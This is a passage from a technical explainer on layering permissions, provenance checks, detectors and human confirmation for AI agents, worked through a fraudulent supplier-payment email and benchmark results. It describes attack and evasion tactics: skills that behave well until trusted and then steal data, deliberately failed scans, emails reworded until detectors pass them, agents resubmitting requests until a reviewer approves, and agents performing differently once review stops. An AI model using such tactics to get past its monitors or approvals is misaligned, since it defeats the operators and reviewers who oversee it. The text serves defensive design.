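
The request separates what the employee asked for from what the email added, and puts a phone number for checking next to the decision. It doesn't label the email as fraud, because the software couldn't know that. The phone number has to come from the firm's records, because a fraudster could include a false one in the email. The software also shouldn't copy free text from the email into the request, because a line such as "account verified by bank" might look like the firm's own information.

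The quality of such a request depends on the records behind it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software identified 107 of 120 steps that broke the user's instructions, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. They recommend showing users such gaps, since a confident but wrong summary could mislead someone who would otherwise have looked more closely. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong. Their design also made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as participants approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised version.

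Software also has to enforce a user's refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the employee rejects the new account, the payment tool should block every later payment to that account, including any attempt to split the €12,000 into smaller payments.

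### When an agent may stop asking

An agent that has handled the same kind of action correctly many times could reasonably stop asking about it. How many times is enough depends on what failure rate the operator can tolerate. Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate ε and that its actions are independent. The chance of *n* actions in a row without a failure is then (1 − ε)^*n*. The largest ε that such a record can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

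ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Approved actions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 149 | 1.99% |
| 299 | 0.997% |
| 598 | 0.4997% |

Taneja and Weber use this calculation to argue against the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough. Ten clean actions are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next action fails would be one in 12, or about 8%, not 25.9%. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that Pheo's own gate still defaults to ten for every class of action that can run without approval.

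Their gate resets the count to zero after a rejection, so an imperfect agent needs far more approvals than the table suggests. The expected number of requests before a run of *n* clean ones is

(1 − *p*^*n*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*n*)

where *p* is the chance that any one request is clean. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, a run of 59 takes 392 requests on average. Someone has to read all of them, and the habituation studies suggest that the last hundred will get less attention than the first.

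The reset also creates a problem, because an agent that can keep restarting will eventually complete a clean run by luck, whatever its failure rate. By the same formula, an agent that fails 25.9% of the time takes about 73 requests on average to complete ten in a row without failing. The 95% confidence applies to one planned series of *n* actions, not to the first lucky series in a long history. An operator could limit restarts, or look at the agent's whole record instead of its latest run.

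Failures can also add up even when the rate per action is low. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions without supervision will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

### Approval is not proof

The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure, but a gate that counts approvals records a failure only if the user rejects the request. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action 5% of the time and its user catches 13.6% of these, as Anthropic's testers did. She then rejects only about 0.7% of all requests as harmful, so the agent has a 67% chance of collecting 59 approvals in a row and appearing safe enough to act without asking. If she caught every harmful action, the chance would be 5%.

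A careful user causes a different problem. Taneja and Weber point out that the record shows how the agent performs under review, while the operator wants to know how it will perform once the review stops. They know of no way to learn this from the record alone. The operator can improve the record by counting outcomes instead of clicks. For example, the firm could count a payment as correct only when the supplier's next statement shows that the money arrived. Even then, the record would cover only payments that passed review.

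An attacker can also behave well until the agent or skill is trusted. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a developer can write a malicious skill that works correctly for 299 runs and steals data on the 300th. We therefore can't infer the developer's intentions from the skill's record. Resetting the count after every update would help only against attacks that need new code, because a skill can also wait for a date or for instructions from a website.

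A good record with one kind of action doesn't carry over to another. Taneja and Weber's gate keeps a separate count for each combination of resource and class of action, so permission to write documentation in one project doesn't extend to reading passwords. It always requires approval for 13 of its 33 classes, including deleting data and running downloaded code, because a clean record doesn't make these actions reversible.

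If the firm makes 20 payments a week to accounts on file, the assistant could make 299 correct payments in 15 weeks, and the manager might then let it make small ones without asking. But those payments wouldn't show whether it handles new accounts correctly. If suppliers change banks ten times a year, 59 confirmed changes would take almost six years, and one missed fraud in that time could cost €12,000. The assistant should therefore keep asking about new accounts, and the employee should keep phoning to confirm them.

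## How should an operator combine the signals into one decision?

When an agent proposes an action, the software around it can allow the action, ask a person, or block it. Permissions, provenance and verdicts may point to different choices. For example, the payment tool might accept an account while a detector flags the email containing the payment request. The operator must decide in advance which signal takes precedence and how much a verdict should count.

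### A procedure in five steps

1. Permission sets the ceiling. The software looks up the rule for this class of action on this resource. If the rule forbids the action, or no rule covers it, the software blocks it and the procedure ends.
2. Provenance determines which permitted actions may run unattended. If the decision to act and every argument that matters come from sources the operator trusts for that purpose, no person needs to be involved. Otherwise the software asks.
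3. The verdict can only tighten the result. A flag may turn "allow" into "ask" or "ask" into "block". A clean verdict changes nothing, however confident the detector is.
4. Confirmation settles what is still uncertain and could do serious damage. If nobody answers in time, the software blocks the action.
5. The software logs every step, including those for actions it allowed.

If "allow" counts as 0, "ask" as 1 and "block" as 2, the result before confirmation is

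max(permission, provenance, verdict)

The maximum can't be lower than any of the three numbers, so a clean verdict (0) can't make up for a permission that blocks (2).

Claude Code already combines its rules in this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow the action. A rule that denies all commands for a cloud service therefore blocks even a command that a narrower rule allows. Operators can also add hooks, which are their own checks that run before these rules. A hook can block a call, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code still applies the deny and ask rules when a hook returns "allow". An operator could therefore run a detector as a hook without letting it override a deny or ask rule.

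AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives a reason for this order in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. If a language model rates a request's risk after reading the same untrusted content as the agent, that content could cause it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS therefore gives fixed rules the final authority and treats a model's rating as an optional input, which the rules check again. OpenAI similarly separates enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that recommends escalation. It warns against relying on advisory checks alone to block actions that must not happen automatically.

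### When a scan fails or never happens

A skill without any flags may have passed every scan, or a scanner may never have finished examining it. Taneja and Weber found 1,574 skills on ClawHub that no detector had flagged but that were missing at least one result. They left these out of their count of clean skills so that a missing result would not count as a pass. In June, 3,185 of ClawHub's 65,175 listings (4.9%) lacked a usable status from at least one of the three scanners that Xiong and Zhang studied. They recommend that a registry treat such cases as unresolved, put them in a separate queue and show why the result is unknown.

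Missing data may be a warning. In Xiong and Zhang's data, file details were missing for 5.1% of the listings that had disappeared by July, but for only 0.4% of those that remained. The gaps weren't random, but listings can disappear for harmless reasons, so this doesn't show that the incomplete ones were dangerous. An attacker might also deliberately make a scan fail, for example by sending an invoice in a password-protected file that the scanner can't open.

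Step 3 should therefore treat the verdict as unknown if the scan failed, is missing, or predates a change to the skill. An unknown verdict can make the decision stricter, just as a flag can. Skills from GitHub or sent as a file by a colleague may have no registry verdict, in which case the operator has to rely on the other controls.

### How far a verdict moves the odds

The odds that an item is bad are the chance that it is bad divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. A verdict changes the odds as follows:

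posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the verdict, and the posterior odds are those after it. For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. For a clean verdict, it is the miss rate divided by the specificity. The LLM scanner in the ClawHub audit had a sensitivity of 61.06% and a specificity of 81.28%, which gives

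flag: 0.6106 / 0.1872 ≈ 3.3
clean: 0.3894 / 0.8128 ≈ 0.48

If one item in 1,000 is bad, an item this scanner flags has about a one in 307 chance of being bad, and an item it clears has about a one in 2,090 chance. The table gives the ratios for all three scanners.

| Scanner | A flag multiplies the odds by | A clean verdict multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Static analysis | 4.7 | 0.82 |
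| VirusTotal | 1.6 | 0.89 |

A flag from static analysis is slightly stronger evidence than one from the LLM scanner, but a clean verdict from static analysis is weak evidence because it misses so much. These ratios are all imprecise. The LLM scanner's flag would multiply the odds by only 2.2 if its sensitivity and specificity were both at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, and by 5.3 if both were at the favourable ends.

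A likelihood ratio also applies only to the kind of material used to measure it. At a 1% false-positive rate, a flag from PIGuard multiplies the odds by about 95 on BIPIA's emails, tables and programming answers, but by only 2.1 on AgentDojo's tool outputs. An operator who uses a vendor's ratio from a different test set could therefore misjudge the odds by a factor of 45.

Multiplying several detectors' likelihood ratios, like multiplying their miss rates, assumes that their errors on harmful items are independent, and it also assumes this for harmless items. For three clean verdicts on ClawHub, the product is 0.48 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.35, but the audit's counts give 0.50. Using the product would put the chance that an unflagged skill needs review at 18% instead of 24%. For three flags, the product is about 25, but the audit has too few such cases to test it.

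The safer method is to treat each combination of results as a single verdict and measure its ratio directly. An operator without enough labelled cases for this can use the ratio of the detector with the best evidence behind it and ignore the others.

### Comparing the costs of allowing, asking and blocking

A probability doesn't determine what to do until the operator also considers what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability of harm after the verdict, *L* the loss if harm occurs, *b* the cost of blocking a legitimate action, *c* the cost of asking, and *q* the chance that the user catches a harmful action when asked. The expected costs are

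allow = *pL*
block = (1 − *p*)*b*
ask = *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose the firm lets its assistant pay accounts whose numbers arrive by email, and one in 1,000 of these payments is fraudulent. Blocking a genuine payment costs €20 in late fees and apologies, asking the employee to confirm a payment costs €0.50 of her time, and she catches half of the frauds she is asked about. These values are illustrative. Suppose also that the detector has the same ratios as ClawHub's LLM scanner. Xiong and Zhang measured those ratios on skills that needed review, and nobody has measured them for fraudulent emails. The table gives the expected costs in euros.

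| Possible loss | Verdict | Allow | Ask | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | Clean | 0.05 | 0.52 | 19.99 | Allow |
| €100 | Flagged | 0.33 | 0.66 | 19.93 | Allow |
| €1,000 | Clean | 0.48 | 0.74 | 19.99 | Allow |
| €1,000 | Flagged | 3.25 | 2.13 | 19.93 | Ask |
| €10,000 | Clean | 4.79 | 2.90 | 19.99 | Ask |
| €10,000 | Flagged | 32.54 | 16.77 | 19.93 | Ask |
| €100,000 | Clean | 47.93 | 24.47 | 19.99 | Block |
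| €100,000 | Flagged | 325.44 | 163.22 | 19.93 | Block |

As the loss grows, the decision moves from "allow" to "block", while the verdict changes the decision for only one of the four amounts. At €1,000, allowing and asking would each cost exactly €1.00 without a verdict, so even weak evidence is enough to decide between them.

The table somewhat understates the verdict's influence because the amounts it lists are far apart. Asking becomes cheaper than allowing when the loss exceeds *c*/(*pq*), which is about €310 after a flag and €2,090 after a clean verdict. Between those amounts, the cheapest choice is to ask after a flag and allow after a clean verdict. For losses from about €11,900 to €81,300, it is to block after a flag and ask after a clean verdict.

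The imagined detector from earlier, which catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, has a much higher ratio. It multiplies the odds by 95 when it flags something and by about 0.05 when it doesn't. The probability of fraud then becomes 8.7% with a flag or 0.005% without one, and the verdict changes every row.

| Possible loss | LLM scanner's ratios: clean / flagged | Imagined detector: clean / flagged |
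|---|---|---|
| €100 | Allow / allow | Allow / ask |
| €1,000 | Allow / ask | Allow / block |
| €10,000 | Ask / ask | Allow / block |
| €100,000 | Block / block | Ask / block |

With this detector, a €10,000 payment could run unattended after a clean verdict, but that is reasonable only if the 95% holds for the fraudster who sent this email. A fraudster who had practised against the detector could always get a clean verdict, so the verdict would be no evidence of honesty. To guard against this, the operator can set the defaults in step 2 as if no verdict existed. If the firm then asks for confirmation when the calculation for a clean verdict favours allowing, the extra cost is always less than *c*, here 50 cents per payment. Blocking when the calculation favours asking can cost nearly €20. An operator might therefore let a clean verdict change the default from blocking to asking, because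 a person still decides.

The decision also depends on how attentive the user is. If the employee caught only 13.6% of frauds, the same rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, asking would no longer be worthwhile for a flagged €1,000 payment. A flagged €10,000 payment would go from "ask" to "block".

The formula for asking also omits the cost of legitimate payments that she refuses by mistake. If each mistaken refusal also costs €20, asking about flagged €1,000 payments stops being worthwhile once she wrongly refuses more than about 6% of them. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests. A mistaken refusal is often easy to correct, though, because the supplier will complain.

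### The supplier's email

Until now, the firm's rules have blocked any payment to an account that isn't on file, so the procedure ends at step 1 and the probability of fraud is irrelevant. Now suppose the firm lets the assistant pay a new account once an employee has confirmed it.

The permission check now returns "ask". The provenance check also returns "ask", because the account number came from an email that anyone could have written. If the detector passes the email, the result is still "ask".

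A prior of 0.1% is too low for the cost comparison because this email announces new bank details. In the earlier example, one in 20 such emails was fraudulent. That information raises the odds of fraud by a factor of about 53, whereas a flag raises them by a factor of 3.3. For a well-written fraudulent email, the verdict's true likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

With *p* = 5% and a loss of €12,000, allowing the payment has an expected cost of €600. Asking the employee to click "approve" costs €300.50, because she would miss half of the frauds, and blocking costs €19. If she has to phone the supplier on the number in the firm's records, asking might cost €5 and catch 99% of frauds. The expected cost is then

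5 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 12,000 = €11

The phone call is therefore the cheapest choice. It stays cheapest for any *p* between about 0.08% and 10.7%, so the firm doesn't need a good estimate of how common fraud is. OpenAI also recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds. A call to a known number provides that check, whereas a click on the assistant's request is barely independent of the email.

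### One trust score or separate gates?

An operator could instead combine all the signals into a single score, as one variant of zero-trust architecture does. NIST contrasts this with a criteria-based system, which grants access only if the request meets every condition for the resource.

Suppose a firm awards 40 points for a clean detector verdict, 30 for a familiar sender, 20 for an employee's request and 30 for an account on file, and allows payments that score at least 80. A supplier's email passes the detector, comes from a familiar address and relates to an invoice that the employee asked the assistant to pay. The payment scores 90 and goes through even though the account isn't on file. A fraudster could have obtained 70 of those points by taking over the supplier's mailbox and rewording the email until it passed the detector. If the firm used separate gates, the one requiring an account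 on file would block the payment regardless of the other signals.

The firm could prevent this by giving an account on file so many points that no payment could pass without one. But the rule would then be a gate, and the other points would only affect payments that had passed it.

With a score, several weak warnings can together justify asking the user when none of them would alone, whereas a set of yes-or-no gates discards how close each result was. NIST also notes that a score-based system can respond to a low total by reducing privileges, for instance by allowing someone to read a file but not change it. An operator can keep these advantages by using a score within step 3 to estimate the probability of harm. The cost comparison is also a kind of score, but it applies only to the options that permission and provenance have left open.

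Xiong and Zhang similarly argue that, for registries, combining the signals into one trust score discards distinctions an operator needs. Metadata and provenance help people find skills, a review assesses a skill's text, the host's rules limit which tools the skill can use, and records from a running agent show what the agent did. Their audit doesn't compare a combined score with separate signals in use, so the argument rests on what each signal measures rather than on experimental results.

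Gates can also fail if the operator defines them too loosely, as an example from OpenAI shows. An invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within the rules, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Neither a high trust score nor a payment rule that checks only the vendor and amount would catch this. The permission in step 1 therefore has to cover the task as well as the tool.

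Gates that check one request at a time can also miss a pattern, such as ten payments just below the limit. NIST describes this weakness in systems that don't take account of a user's recent history. The firm can add a gate for the weekly total, and AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends rate limits for the same purpose.

### What if false alarms stop legitimate work?

If a detector can make a decision stricter but never more lenient, its false alarms add work that its clean verdicts can't offset. A detector that flags many harmless items could make the agent useless. An attacker might also trigger alarms to delay a firm's payments.

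Taneja and Weber suggest that an operator's policy could hold every action of a skill for approval when the registry hasn't rated that skill clean, but they haven't tested this. On ClawHub, at least one of the registry's detectors objects to 35,361 of the 66,192 skills in their data, so an operator who applied the rule after any objection would have to supervise 53% of the skills. The share would be about 38% if only the registry's final verdict counted, and about 0.3% if only "malicious" counted.

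The damage from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. With the values used above, a detector checking 1,000 payments of €1,000 each flags about 187 genuine payments and has a 61% chance of flagging the one fraudulent payment. If each flag leads to a question, the questions cost about €94 and prevent an average of €305 in fraud. If each flag blocks the payment, the firm prevents about €611 in fraud but loses €3,740 by delaying genuine payments, so the detector does more harm than good. A flag should therefore normally move the result by one step, from "allow" to "ask", and the operator should reserve automatic blocking for detectors with a high likelihood ratio or for very large losses.

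The operator can also limit which actions a flag affects. The assistant can still summarise a flagged email or find the matching invoice, as long as it must ask before paying. Someone with the authority to approve the payment can then release it. This is consistent with step 3, which stops the detector from overriding a permission but doesn't change what the employee can approve.

Some warnings are too frequent to be worth acting on. Taneja and Weber built two more rules for their gate, one for commands that send data to a fixed web address and one for commands that contain a password. The rules fired on 4.4% and 1.5% of the skills that every scanner had rated clean. Taneja and Weber left both out because the extra holds would have added to approval fatigue. They admit that the comparison with their existing rules isn't entirely fair, since one of those, the rule for downloaded code, fires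 on 2.25% of the same skills. They had checked that rule's precision but hadn't checked the precision of the two they dropped.

OpenAI warns that too much friction drives users towards tools with fewer controls. It recommends telling the operator which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. For the firm, "blocked: new account, call the supplier to release" is more useful than "blocked: high risk".

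### High-impact actions and the confidence score

Published guidance from security specialists supports much of this procedure. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend sending high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score, and letting low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. The control they consider most important is refusing any tool call that no rule permits, which corresponds to step 1.

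The cost comparison gives the same result for a €10,000 payment, where the firm should ask under either verdict. It can also be used to define "high impact", which the summary leaves open. With the values above and no verdict, the firm should ask the employee to confirm any action whose possible loss exceeds €1,000. If each question took ten times as much of the employee's time, the threshold would be €10,000.

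The two differ for very large losses. In the calculation, blocking a €100,000 payment is cheaper than asking an employee who catches half of the frauds. For asking to be cheaper, she would have to catch at least 59% of frauds after a clean verdict and 94% after a flag. Sending such payments to a person therefore makes sense only if the person does more than click a button. AWS's approval guidance allows for this by requiring stricter approval for financial transactions, which can mean several reviewers or a check through a separate channel.

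AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* gives a person the final decision on payments and other high-consequence operations, but warns that approval becomes reflexive if every action needs it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes Amazon's Brandwine, who expects reviewers to start well and "pretty quickly" do a poor job. These positions are compatible if few actions count as high-consequence. A firm that changes a supplier's bank details ten times a year can confirm each change by phone.

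The guidance treats stopping an agent differently from letting one act. Rittenhouse and Johnson want circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse's summary of the work, also distinguishes behaviour that software should contain at once from behaviour that needs human judgement. This matches the rule that a detector may make a decision stricter on its own. Suspending an agent by mistake usually causes some delay, but the operator may be unable to recover a mistaken payment.

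None of these documents reports an experiment comparing other policies with sending every high-impact action to a person. AWS also sells the products it recommends for enforcing the controls, and the SANS Institute lists a session on calibrating automated responses as sponsored by AWS. The advice seems sound mainly because it follows from the tradeoffs, and an operator facing different tradeoffs could reasonably draw the boundary elsewhere.

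### Using the log to correct the estimates

An operator can use the log to replace invented values with measured ones. OpenAI recommends recording, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its destination, any approvals, and what changed as a result. The operator should also record the detector's version and score, the source of each important argument, and any scan that failed. AWS also records when the software notified a reviewer and when the reviewer answered. These times could reveal a reviewer who approves large payments within two seconds.

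The agent must not be able to alter these records. Taneja and Weber's gate cryptographically signs each record and links it to the previous one, so later changes can be detected. Each check adds about 12 kilobytes, or roughly 120 megabytes for 10,000 actions. That is little storage for an office, but in their tests the gate slowed from 67 checks a second to fewer than 20 as the store grew over its first 15,000 checks.

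Some of the values are easy to measure. The firm can estimate the cost of asking from response times, and complaints from suppliers can help it estimate the cost of wrongly blocking a payment. It can estimate *q* by occasionally inserting harmless test requests with false account numbers and recording how often the employee notices. The base rate of fraud is much harder to measure. If the rate is one in 1,000 and the firm makes 1,000 relevant payments a year, it will see about one fraud a year, too few to detect even a doubling of the rate for several years. The firm will have to use figures from its bank or from similar firms.

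AWS suggests replacing prior approval with later review for a type of operation once the agent's recommendations, the person's decisions and the outcomes consistently agree. It also suggests restoring prior approval if the results get worse. It expects some limits to stay in place however well the agent performs. For the firm, one would be never letting the assistant change phone numbers in the supplier records, because the employee relies on those numbers to check everything else.

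## How well do layered systems work in practice?

In the procedure above, a detector's verdict can only make a decision stricter. Several commercial systems also let a clean verdict make a decision more lenient, usually to show users fewer confirmation prompts.

### What a flag triggers in four systems

ClawHub's first automatic checks relied on VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the partnership, the registry packs a new skill into one file and computes its hash. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that hash, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the skill, and a language model built on Google's Gemini summarises what the code and instructions do. A "benign" result approves the skill automatically. A "suspicious" result adds a warning but leaves the skill available, and a "malicious" result blocks the download. The registry repeats the scan daily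 in case a clean skill turns malicious.

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub checked skills in more steps. An automated judge, which Koc and colleagues call ClawScan, runs after the three scanners described earlier and issues the final verdict and a skill card. ClawScan reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts. A warning from SkillSpector doesn't block a skill by itself. If the registry acts on ClawScan's verdicts as OpenClaw announced, it blocks only the 206 skills labelled malicious and attaches warnings to the 25,504 labelled suspicious. None of these steps limits what a skill can do after installation, which depends on the settings of the agent that runs it.

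Google's design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, controls the agent while it works. Before the agent opens a new website, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version used only the second list. The page classifier described earlier runs while the agent plans its next step. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then compares the proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.

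The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't pass instructions to it directly. Google Cloud says the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Parker claims only that the critic adds a layer of defence, and notes that it has less context than the planner. The critic would probably be no better than Claude Code's action classifier at spotting the false account number in the supplier's email.

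Some of Chrome's limits don't depend on a model's judgement. The agent must ask the user before it visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a stored password, which the model can't read directly. When the model writes a web address, ordinary software allows it only if it is a known public one, because an invented address could carry private data.

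The table compares these two systems with Claude Code and Codex, whose checks earlier sections described.

| System | What a flag does | What a clean verdict does | Limits that hold whatever a detector returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Adds a warning or blocks the download | Approves the skill | None after installation |
| Chrome (page classifier) | Stops actions based on the page | Nothing | Confirmation for listed sites and sign-ins; restricted web addresses |
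| Claude Code (action classifier) | Blocks the action | Lets the action run without asking | The operator's "deny" and "ask" rules |
| Codex (reviewer) | Keeps the action inside the sandbox | Lets the action leave the sandbox | The sandbox, for actions the reviewer hasn't approved |

In ClawHub, Claude Code and Codex, a clean verdict replaces a person's decision. This may lose little protection when people approve almost everything, but an attacker who evades the detector gains an approval. In Chrome, an attacker who evades the page classifier still faces the critic and the user confirmations. But Chrome also uses a variant of the critic to decide which new sites the agent may visit, so a mistaken approval gives the agent more access.

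Parker publishes no error rates for any of these layers. Google runs automated attacks against the system and uses the results to guide changes, but Parker doesn't say how often the attacks succeed.

### What each defence stops and what it costs

Benchmarks provide the missing numbers, but only for research systems and simpler detectors. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates results from AgentDojo's published runs with GPT-4o on 76 tasks. Without a defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 67.1% of tasks when nobody attacked it. A detector cut attack success to 7.9%, but task completion also fell, to 42.1%. A tool filter, a crude form of permission in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, cut attack success about as much, to 6.5%, without reducing task completion,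 which was 69.7%.

A newer agent gained even less from a detector. In the *AutoDojo* (2026) tests, DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted more than 90% of fixed attacks without any defence. Adding the PIGuard detector stopped the rest but reduced task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place, more often than fixed attacks had without it.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same open model, gemma-4-26B. Their own system, NOMOS, uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed rules, which ordinary software applies to every tool call. The banking policy became three rules. The main one allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history.

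| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with rules a model writes | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The agent behind NOMOS was still easy to fool. In 122 of 288 attacked runs, it tried to make a call containing the attacker's account or password, and the gate blocked every one. In eight other runs, the agent responded to an injection by paying someone already in the transaction history. The rule allowed those payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250.

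One banking task closely resembles the supplier's email. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. Progent generated its rules from the user's request, which didn't include the account number, so the rules could allow a payment to an attacker's account. Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from this task and a similar one. NOMOS blocked payments to the attacker, but it also blocked the genuine payment. It can only allow or block a tool call, so it can't hold the payment while someone phones the supplier.

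How much such rules reduce task completion depends on the type of work. In tests without attacks, NOMOS lowered completion by 5 percentage points on travel tasks, 8 on banking, 23 on office work and 76 on Slack, where it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Only the office and Slack losses are clearly larger than chance would explain. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to tasks in which the agent must act on something it finds while reading, such as a person or web page that the user didn't name. They work for Corners, the company that developed NOMOS, and wrote the policies for all four groups of tasks.

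In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini on AgentPI, a benchmark they built around these tasks, in which the agent must use what it reads to decide what to do. Progent stopped almost all attacks that tried to make the agent call an unauthorised tool, but with it the agent completed fewer than 30% of harmless tasks. When an attack changed only an argument, such as an account number, Progent did little better than no defence. This fits the bill-paying result, where the tool was correct and only the destination was wrong.

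The same tests show how defences affect running time. Task Shield, which has a model compare each instruction and tool call with the user's task, took about 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent. MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls, took 1.9 times as long and used 2.1 times as many input tokens. Progent took 21% less time than the undefended agent, but mainly because it ended tasks early by refusing calls. An operator who looked only at attack success and speed would greatly overrate it. Fixed rules take almost no time to apply. NOMOS, for example, needs about three microseconds per decision.

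### Adding layers one at a time

Most benchmark studies compare one defence with another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) comes closest to measuring what each layer adds for an agent. The study tested two open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 13 tasks involving tools such as email, files and industrial settings. Each combination of model and defence had 156 attacked runs and 78 harmless ones.

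The strictest permission system in the study, the task monitor, allows only the calls and arguments that the user's task requires, and stops confidential data from leaving. A weaker version checks arguments against general rules, and the weakest only lists permitted tools. Each pair of figures in the table shows the share of attacks that achieved their goal, then the share of harmless tasks completed.

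| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 50% | 86% / 99% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% / 37% | 0% / 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% / 78% | 67% / 99% |
| Argument checks | 9% / 68% | 22% / 95% |
| Task monitor | 1% / 71% | 8% / 99% |
| Task monitor, marked text and a detector | 0% / 44% | 0% / 100% |

With the larger model, the detector helped against attacks that the monitor didn't stop. All of these attacks came from one task, in which the agent was supposed to write a status report and an injection told it to write a false one. The monitor allowed this because writing the report was permitted, but the detector could find the planted instruction before the agent followed it. With the smaller model, the monitor already stopped 99% of attacks, and adding the text defences mainly prevented the agent from doing its work.

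No attacks succeeded against the larger model with the detector alone, but they all came from fixed templates, so this result doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Both models are also much weaker than current commercial ones.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval only in a simulation. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model and that the reviewer catches 90% of bad requests at first but becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. Asking the reviewer about the most dangerous actions made no difference because the task monitor had already blocked them all. Asking about milder actions whenever the agent had read untrusted content reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. In every run with the reviewer but no monitor, the model kept submitting requests until the reviewer approved a dangerous action. Limiting the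 model to one request per run reduced its success rate to 17%.

These figures describe the assumed reviewer, and real people may behave differently. The simulation also assumed that stronger attacks succeed more often, but Aljumaily and colleagues rejected that assumption after testing it on a real model. The conclusion about repeated requests is more reliable, because a reviewer's misses, like a detector's, add up over many attempts even when the miss rate is small.

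*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower test of whether attackers could make a model reveal secrets. A filter on the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks by itself. A stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still leaked, but its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each of those defences alone. Combining weak layers therefore limited the damage but did not work as well as the output filter. Stopping the test early could have understated the risk, since one defence leaked in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277.

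A stack can also perform worse than expected from tests of its individual layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied jailbreaks, attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. A stack of six safeguards failed in 57.3% of cases, compared with the 47.3% predicted from each safeguard's separate results. A stack of seven refused 83% of harmless prompts, though at least one of the seven had refused only 60% when tested alone. Jailbreaks differ from injections, but the result is a good reason to test the whole stack instead of estimating its performance from the layers.

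Two studies of complete systems report better results. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), four defences together reduced successful injections in a group of cooperating agents from 31.2% to 4.2% and increased running time by 4.7%. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a language model judges only the 3.1% of actions that two earlier layers can't settle. The system blocked 96.8% of attacks and preserved 96.4% of legitimate use on its own benchmark. It did worse for GitHub and shopping agents, where a legitimate value often comes from a page instead of the user's request.

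None of these studies used real models and real users to test detectors, permissions, provenance and confirmation together. The order of the layers in the firm's procedure is therefore based mainly on reasoning and on measurements of separate parts.

### Malicious skills that passed ClawHub's checks

Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the registry introduced VirusTotal and ClawScan. It found five that the registry hadn't blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The last column of the table is an inference from the earlier sections, since Unit 42 didn't test these controls.

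| Skill | What went wrong | What could have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
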